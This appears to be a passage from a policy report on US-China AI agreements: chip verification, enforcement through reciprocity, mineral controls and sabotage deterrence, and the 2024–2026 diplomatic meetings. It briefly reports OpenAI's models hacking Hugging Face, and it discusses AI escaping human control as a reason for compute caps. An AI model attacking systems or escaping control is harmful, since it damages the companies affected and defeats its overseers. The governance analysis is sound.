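| Counting chips in person | No | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | No | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing readings with those of approved work | No | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running declared work | No, but similar chips help | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors beside the AI chips | Only the added processor | Medium | 2–5 years |
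| Locating chips by signal delay | Yes | High | 2–4 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Yes | Medium | 1–4 years |

These estimates date from November 2024 and measure time from the start of serious work. In April 2026, Ansari still classed licensing built into chips and cryptographic proof of training as research projects, while physical inspections were ready to use. Ansari also cites an estimate that mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

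Secure processors are a compromise between on-chip and off-chip verification. Engineers would put one of these small computers beside each AI chip and seal both in a box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with the box. The processor could record or restrict what the chip does. It can be far simpler and slower than an AI chip, so both governments could examine it more easily. Companies could add it to either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips.

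*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments in monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical layers of verification, which they think a determined government could probably evade until researchers make substantial progress.

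Ansari worries that governments have limited time to get verification features added to chips. This is easiest while a few companies make all the advanced chips, a period Ansari expects to end between about 2032 and 2036. The deadline matters less for an agreement between the United States and China, because each could order its own manufacturers to add the features. However, each would have difficulty convincing the other that the features worked as claimed.

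### Chips that the other side never trusted

A shared supply chain would not have solved that problem either. In 2025 Chinese officials said Nvidia's H20 might contain backdoors, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would have been very unlikely to accept records signed by Nvidia chips as proof of what American companies were doing. Washington had more reason to trust Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres and could have required the chips to report their location. On-chip verification would therefore have helped mainly the United States, which can still use it for any new Nvidia chips China buys.

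The two sides might lose little by giving up on-chip verification. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers independently had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 88% (1 − 0.7⁶), compared with 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) without the on-chip layer. The 30% is illustrative, but the loss would be small at most plausible values, as long as the other five layers worked.

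That reply is convincing for data centres that inspectors can enter, where they can use power sensors, limit connections and re-run computations regardless of who made the chips. It is weaker for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching misuse at declared sites but only a 30% chance of finding a secret one, a careful cheater faces a 30% risk. If China's chip factories remained closed, even perfect monitoring at Horinger could not reveal chips that Huawei had sent elsewhere.

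## Enforcing an agreement by retaliation

A government that catches its rival breaking an AI agreement has no court to appeal to, and once the supply chains are separate, it cannot cut off the rival's chip supply. It could still stop complying itself, withhold something else the rival needs, or try to disable the project that broke the rules.

### Answering a breach in kind

Washington and Moscow relied mainly on reciprocity, meaning that a breach by one side frees the other to do the same. If China exceeded a compute cap, for example, the United States would no longer have to respect it. This threat deters a government that prefers mutual restraint to a race, as long as the other side can respond before that government benefits from the breach. If it can't, the government may be tempted by breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and racing ahead before the other side can respond.

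The gain from a breakout depends on how fast the violator can add computing power, how long the other side takes to notice, and how fast it can then catch up. The United States can add compute much faster than China. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Nvidia ships in about 14 days as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year (880,000 ÷ 23 million × 365). The United States could therefore match a year of Huawei's output hidden from inspectors with two weeks of Nvidia's, while Huawei, at its 2026 rate, would need 26 years to match a hidden year of Nvidia's output.

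That comparison leaves out other chipmakers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. The 14 days also counts Nvidia chips that go to customers outside the United States, which Washington could not simply put to work in American data centres. Different assumptions give different answers:

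| One year of output | Compared with | Days needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 | 14 |
| Huawei, 2026 | The 72% of Nvidia's output that might stay in the United States | 19 |
| Huawei, 2026 | Google's TPUs alone, at the rate of the third quarter | 40 |
| All Chinese chipmakers, 2026 | The whole American-centred chain, 2026 | 11–12 |
| Huawei, 2028, with Chinese memory only | Nvidia, 2028 | 4 |
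| Huawei, 2030, in Epoch AI's generous scenario | Nvidia at its 2028 level | 44–66 |

None of these figures includes the chips each country already has. Suppose a cap froze both countries at their end-of-2025 levels, roughly 2 million H100-equivalents for China and 14 million for the United States. If China hid a year of Huawei's output, its total would rise to 2.9 million, and the United States would still have about five times as much. If the United States secretly kept 72% of a year of Nvidia's output, its total would rise to about 31 million, more than fifteen times China's.

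The 14-day figure also holds only if the factories are already running. If an agreement had stopped AI chip production, new chips would take months to arrive. Epoch AI allows five months between starting work on a memory wafer and finishing a Huawei chip, and Nvidia's chips go through similar steps. An agreement that lets factories stay open therefore makes both cheating and responding faster.

Reciprocity depends more on the two blocs producing similar amounts of compute than on their having separate supply chains. Each government needs some supply of its own, because if China relied on South Korean memory, it could not build more chips once South Korea stopped selling to it. But an independent supply is of little use if it is too small. Huawei may need no foreign memory by 2028, but Nvidia would still match Huawei's annual output in four days.

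China's threat to resume training would be stronger if Washington cared mainly about whether anyone built a dangerous AI system, and less about who had more chips. A tenth of China's present compute, running at 40% of its peak speed, could reach even Aguirre's loose limit of 10²⁷ calculations in less than five months. If American leaders had signed a cap because they thought any system trained with that much compute might escape control, they would not want China to resume such training, even if American companies could train larger models. Nuclear deterrence is similar, since a country with only a few warheads can still do terrible damage.

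A government with that fear would also be reluctant to carry out the threat, because it would be punishing one dangerous training run by starting another. A threat of limited retaliation is easier to believe. If China hid 100,000 H100-equivalents, the United States could add the same number, which is less than two days of Nvidia's output, and offer to shut them down once China complied. Retaliation in kind works best against violations that build up slowly, because it can't undo a breach that has already produced a dangerous model.

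### If China's chip industry grows

Beijing has good reason to doubt a deal it could not enforce. A larger chip industry would let it retaliate against an American breach and make it less vulnerable to a sudden cut in supplies. But the growth Epoch AI expects would not be enough. Even in the generous scenario for 2030, Huawei would need six to eight years to produce what Nvidia would produce in one year at its 2028 level.

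The United States might find a deal less attractive as China caught up, because a Chinese violation would be larger and take longer to respond to. But in the same scenario, Nvidia could still match a year of Huawei's output in about two months, so until 2030 the United States would lose little of its ability to retaliate.

A stronger Chinese industry would also make having no deal worse for Washington. If American officials expect China to stay far behind, they can keep their lead without signing anything, but if they expect it to catch up, a cap that preserves today's ratio becomes more attractive to them just when Beijing has most reason to refuse it. American policy has so far aimed at the widest possible gap. Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out that goal in 2022. A government that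 holds to it will find it hard to accept any agreement that lets China become strong enough to enforce its side.

Expectations about China's compute growth matter here as much as the actual growth. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 partly because it mistakenly believed Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The two governments could disagree about how fast China's compute is growing, and so about what deal would be fair, long before anyone knows who is right.

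### Minerals for chips

China can punish the United States more effectively by withholding minerals than by building chips. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The United States also depends on China for rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. Triolo notes that every American missile guidance system contains such magnets.

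Each side can therefore cut off the other's supplies if the other breaks a deal. This threat works when losing the supplies would hurt the cheating side more than cheating would help it, and when the side making the threat would accept its own trade losses. Neither side has to match the other's chip production.

The two governments have already used chip and mineral controls against each other. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls. In April 2025, as the two countries raised tariffs on each other, China also began requiring licences to export magnets and seven rare earths. By June they had reached a first deal, in which China would resume rare-earth exports and the United States would end some of its own export curbs, as Ticong reported in *Trump Declares Rare Earth Deal With China a ‘GREAT’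 Win* (2025).

The dispute escalated again that autumn. The US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extended its export controls to companies at least half-owned by firms on its restricted lists. On 9 October, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls. President Trump responded with an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software, according to AsiaOne's *How Trump and Xi went from tariff war to trade truce* (2026). Later that month in South Korea, he and President Xi agreed on a truce.

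The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. China suspended its October controls and promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a legal briefing, says the United States suspended its rule in direct return for China's suspension.

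No outside body enforced this truce, and it has lasted more than a year. In September 2026 the two governments extended it by two months, which China said would create a stable environment for economic cooperation (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). On 9 November, China extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

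A week later, on 16 November, the United States tested the truce by issuing a rule that required data centres abroad serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. The rule also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the rule was meant to stop people getting around existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures.

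The rule could hurt China badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Beijing could have retaliated just by letting the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

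So the threat of losing minerals did not stop the United States from adding a major chip restriction, but it may have delayed others. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had put off restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, mutual dependence also protected suspected smugglers, a drawback for an agreement that relies on controlling where chips go.

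China's restraint in November may have had other causes. Xi faces a major party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Washington, and China probably planned the extension before it knew how the United States would enforce the new rule. Stronger evidence for mutual dependence comes from 2025, when China's mineral controls helped get Washington to back down.

The truce tested enforcement but hardly tested detection, because governments publish their export controls and tariffs, so each side knew at once what the other had done. A secret training run would be much harder to spot. The two sides also disagreed about whether the November rule was a breach, because the United States saw it as closing a loophole. A compute cap would need terms precise enough for both governments to recognise a violation. Otherwise, each would describe its own new measures as enforcement and accuse the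 other of cheating.

Some specialists doubt that such threats are good tools. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Triolo argues that both governments have overused their supply chains as weapons, harming companies and allies without gaining stable leverage. Mineral controls hurt carmakers and other manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. That makes them hard to justify as a response to a small violation, though the threat to use them may be more believable against a large one.

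A threat to cut off supplies also weakens as the target country finds other suppliers. Suppose the United States would gain 10 units of value from breaching a compute cap and lose 3 for each year it went without Chinese minerals. The threat would deter a breach only if replacing those minerals took more than three years and four months. Triolo thinks that replacement will take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars, and that China's controls will constrain American policy for at least a decade. Some American officials hope to reduce the dependence substantially within one year.

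If the two blocs separated fully, in minerals as well as chips, neither government could retaliate by cutting off supplies the other needs. Both are working towards this, and the truce gives them time to prepare for when it ends. The United States is paying for new mineral supplies, and Beijing has held back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

However, the United States and China may not end their dependence on each other for chips and minerals at the same speed. If China learned to make all its own chips while the United States still needed Chinese minerals, China could threaten to stop mineral exports, but the United States could no longer threaten to withhold chips. An agreement might survive that, because the United States could still threaten to outbuild China. The two threats are very different, but a deal only needs each to outweigh what the other side could gain by cheating. The agreement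 would become fragile if the United States then found other sources of minerals before China could match American chip production.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A weaker power could also threaten to disable its rival's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a strategy around this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even if it was attacked first.

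If a country tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Hendrycks and colleagues expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They reason that the rivals' survival is in danger if the country loses control of its AI, and that the country may become powerful enough to threaten them deliberately if it keeps control. A government that foresees this response has much less to gain from starting such a project. On this view, deterrence follows from each state's own interests and does not need a treaty, though it could also support one.

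MAIM would suit China's position better than reciprocity does. China can put an American data centre at risk without matching Nvidia's output or waiting for its mineral controls to hurt American factories.

The proposal assumes that each government can see the other's projects well enough to tell when one becomes threatening. Since satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, a government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose 5 of a rival's 100 large projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies identify 90% of the dangerous projects but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. On average, they would flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their warnings would be wrong.

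An agreement could make such mistakes rarer, since declared training runs and inspections would give each side better information. They would also show each side what to target. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, that exposure is a reason to refuse inspections, but it helps MAIM, because the threat works only if projects remain vulnerable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down, but the paper also raises serious objections. Attacks on AI projects could escalate into a military conflict. If developers protected their projects very well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Deterrence would also probably delay the most advanced AI without stopping it for good.

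One answer to the first objection comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' case against racing. They expect an American crash programme for superintelligence to end in extreme escalation anyway, with human extinction as the worst foreseeable outcome. If they are right, the risk of escalation is a reason to prefer MAIM to an open race, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to a negotiated limit, which might avoid both the race and the attacks.

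The objection about well-protected projects is harder to answer. Companies already have strong reasons to secure their data centres against thieves and hackers, and every improvement makes quiet sabotage more difficult. Separate supply chains would do the same, because a country that makes its own chips no longer has to fear backdoors in its rival's. Sabotage would then depend more on methods that the other side could not overlook and might treat as acts of war.

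On the point about delay, Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the early American attempt to keep a nuclear monopoly also gave way to deterrence only as arsenals grew, and that deterrence then lasted. But nuclear deterrence requires a government to attack only if it is attacked, while MAIM requires it to attack first, in peacetime, because of what it thinks a rival's computer program might become. That threat is believable when the danger is obvious and close. It is much less believable for ordinary violations of a compute cap, such as a few thousand undeclared chips, because no government is likely to risk a war over them.

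## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2024

The US and Chinese governments have not yet had to enforce an AI agreement, because neither would gain much by breaking anything they have agreed so far. They discussed AI at five main meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. Officials have sometimes claimed more in interviews than their governments put in writing, so the table lists interview claims and written statements separately.

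| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | Nothing further | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further | Use pledge |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | It will help keep advanced models from non-state actors (US) | None yet |
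| Washington, September 2026 | There will be an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | No new guardrails (US) | Incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should stay under human control (China only) | Humans should be involved in military decisions (US) | Use pledge |

### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva talks were mostly about military uses of AI. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the talks' failure on the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

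In Lima six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, neither president made the promise conditional on the other's. Each government already thought the policy wise, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it.

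The pledge covers only the decision to launch, not the information used to make it. A president could therefore keep the pledge and still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an incoming attack.

### A dialogue and a line for warnings

Official talks on AI resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep the most capable models from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue. As reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting AI and improving its governance but did not mention non-state actors. A dialogue commits the two sides only to meeting, whereas a joint effort to keep models from criminals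 and terrorists would be the start of a supplier agreement.

Bessent expected the first meeting within four to eight weeks, but it took about eighteen. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese ministries first had to settle whom to send, and that Beijing wanted technical talks, not political ones. Two senior economic officials, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, eventually met in New York in September. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

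Bessent proposed there that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi approved a channel for this in Washington a few days later. The two governments published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They match almost word for word, with two differences. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says that both sides agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

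Neither government presented the channel as a major achievement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed it seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. According to the same document, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

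The texts leave out most of what a working channel needs. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a notification should contain. The 1963 hotline agreement was more specific about each side's duties.

The threshold matters because the two governments might judge the same incident differently. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. If an American model did the same to a Chinese company, Washington might treat it as a commercial matter while Beijing treated it as an attack. Washington could warn Beijing only if it knew about the incident, and it would usually rely on the developer to report it. Even an incident channel therefore requires each government to have some control over its own companies.

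### Whether the November dialogue met

On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

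The November round had therefore probably not happened by 24 November, unless the two governments count the presidents' conversation about AI as that round. It is unclear whether officials met in the last days of the month.

### Human control of military decisions

Bessent announced the most ambitious pledge so far in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first promise is broader. For example, some warships have automatic guns that fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Putting AI in control of such guns would break the first promise but probably not the second.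 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

China's account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House in September. Bessent may still have described the conversation correctly, since official summaries leave a lot out. But Beijing could later deny making the pledge without contradicting its own account, which it could not do with the Lima statement.

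Officials' remarks are an unreliable guide to policy. On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). Yet his own Treasury secretary had just proposed a formal channel to China (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

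### What the agreements test

None of these agreements depends on inspectors or a shared chokepoint. The two pledges on use include no way to check compliance, and no agreement limits models, training runs or chips. The agreements therefore don't test the three premises of the case against a two-bloc world, which concern chokepoints and what each side can see.

These results don't show whether two blocs make agreements easier or harder. People who think they make agreements easier would expect two governments to set up a hotline quickly, while people who think the opposite would expect agreements only where nobody has to verify or enforce anything. Evidence favoring one view over the other would have to come from a supplier agreement or a compute cap, and neither government has publicly proposed a cap.

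The meetings are also weak evidence that two parties bargain more easily than many. Washington and Beijing were the only parties in Geneva in 2024 as well, and they achieved nothing there, so the number of parties cannot explain the difference between 2024 and 2026.

### Why the talks restarted

The split in chip supply is one possible explanation for why talks resumed in May 2026, since it was much further along than in 2024. But the two presidents made the Lima pledge when Nvidia was supplying most of China's AI chips, and that pledge is still the only promise about AI and weapons that both governments have put in writing. A growing split also does not easily explain why talks resumed in May in particular.

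More capable models better explain the timing of Trump and Xi's agreement to hold a dialogue. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so that they could protect their systems. The programme grew to 150 members in 15 countries. No member was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue about five weeks after the announcement, which MacCarthy and Schonander call the turning point.

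Fear of misuse by non-state actors gave the two governments a common interest. Bessent first said the purpose of the talks was to prevent such misuse, and some Chinese experts share the concern. A text from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that small groups or individuals could acquire biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. It adds that governments could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. However, the September texts refer only to AI's "risks and benefits", so the two governments have not yet put in writing a common aim on non-state actors.

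Trade bargaining probably explains the form of the AI talks. By September, the two economic teams were in their eighth round of consultations, so they had regular meetings where they could add AI to the agenda. Each side also wanted something else from the other, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, according to Roytburg. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may have to settle the tariff truce. Tying AI to trade is risky because a trade dispute could end the AI dialogue too, as the dispute over Taiwan halted nuclear talks in 2024.

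Another explanation, from Chinese commentators, is that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. Asia Times (2026) reports that they cite the partnerships China formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July. Those partnerships could have influenced the September summit but not the May decision to start a dialogue.

The existing trade talks and alarm about Mythos explain most of what happened, and neither depended on separate chip supplies. Beijing would have worried just as much about a model that could find flaws in software used worldwide if every AI chip still came from the American-centred supply chain. It matters more that both countries develop advanced models, since a warning channel is of little use to a government with nothing to warn about. Xi similarly said in Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026) that both countries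 are leading nations in AI and so have a responsibility to manage it.

### How much to ask of the dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to consist of regular meetings where technical experts from both governments exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, rather than negotiate. The experts would discuss only cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt whatever precautions it found useful, without waiting for the other.

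They would also exclude the most contentious subjects, including export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop releasing open models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its companies. The Geneva talks failed after drifting into trade, which supports their case for a narrow agenda. Holding the first dialogue of 2026 within trade consultations made that more likely to happen again.

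Parallel action works for precautions that benefit a country whatever its rival does. Suppose a country gives up 1 unit of benefit to run a safety test that prevents 3 units of damage at home. It will run the test even if its rival doesn't, and it also benefits from learning a better method from the rival. Suppose instead that a country gives up 4 units to pause a dangerous project, which reduces the expected damage to both countries by 3 units each. A country that pauses alone loses 1 (3 − 4), but if both pause, each gains 2 (6 − 4). Neither will pause unless it expects the other to, so they need an agreement to pause.

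Others therefore want more. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. He agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that export controls should stay out of the talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, autonomous military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines can come only after smaller exchanges have restored some trust.

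In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with promises everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with a version of the alert system, probably because it requires the least of them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would go much further, banning large training runs and placing inspectors in chip factories. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with its supporters mainly about how much time is left. Governments have time to build trust through technical exchanges if dangerous AI is decades away, but if it is only a few years away, a dialogue that took eighteen weeks to hold its first meeting is far too slow. However, urgency does not make inspections more acceptable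 to Beijing or Washington, and failed treaty negotiations could also end the existing exchanges.

Open models are a problem for every version of the dialogue, because neither government can recall them. China's leading models are almost all open, and the Trump administration encourages American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts work together to make open models safer, which they admit is an unsolved technical problem. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its attempts to use them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model.

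### What Chinese experts want

Chinese proposals give more attention to military risks than MacCarthy and Schonander do. Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, warns that AI is moving into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making while the opportunity to cooperate narrows. Another text from Tsinghua CISS argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that both countries should also consider AI's possible benefits there. It recommends using unofficial meetings of scholars and retired officers to help find red lines that both countries could accept. This position is compatible with the Lima pledge, which keeps a human in charge of the launch decision but allows AI elsewhere in the system.

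The most detailed Chinese agenda is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. Chinese officials involved in the negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one.

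That last question would make the channel more like an enforceable agreement. A government that stays silent about an incident may have hidden it or may not have known about it, and the other side would need evidence to tell which. Verification would then be a problem even for the least demanding kind of agreement.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plans overlap with this. He said in a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This looks achievable because both governments already take an interest in models before release and neither would have to show the other its chips.

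### China's preference for larger forums

Beijing does not regard a two-party dialogue as sufficient. When a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue was closer to the American approach and marked a change in China's position, Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Guo also said that China is willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump had told the UN General Assembly a few days earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

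In July 2026 China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries. That figure probably includes China, since Asia Times counted 28 partners. No major Western democracy joined. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

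This preference does not prevent bilateral agreements, since China accepted the incident channel while promoting the UN. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of their approach to nuclear proliferation between themselves before inviting others to join a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral exchange could eventually grow into a wider network of technical officials. They would keep it separate from China's organisation and from an American-led coalition discussed at a recent G7 meeting.

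A supplier agreement would conflict most with China's coalition. If Beijing joined Washington in withholding advanced models or chips from other countries, it would have to deny technology to some of the governments it has promised to share it with. Beijing could more easily agree to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and criminals, because its partners fear those groups too. A compute cap would also be difficult, because developing countries with few chips might object to two governments setting the world's limits without them, and Beijing has presented itself as their advocate.
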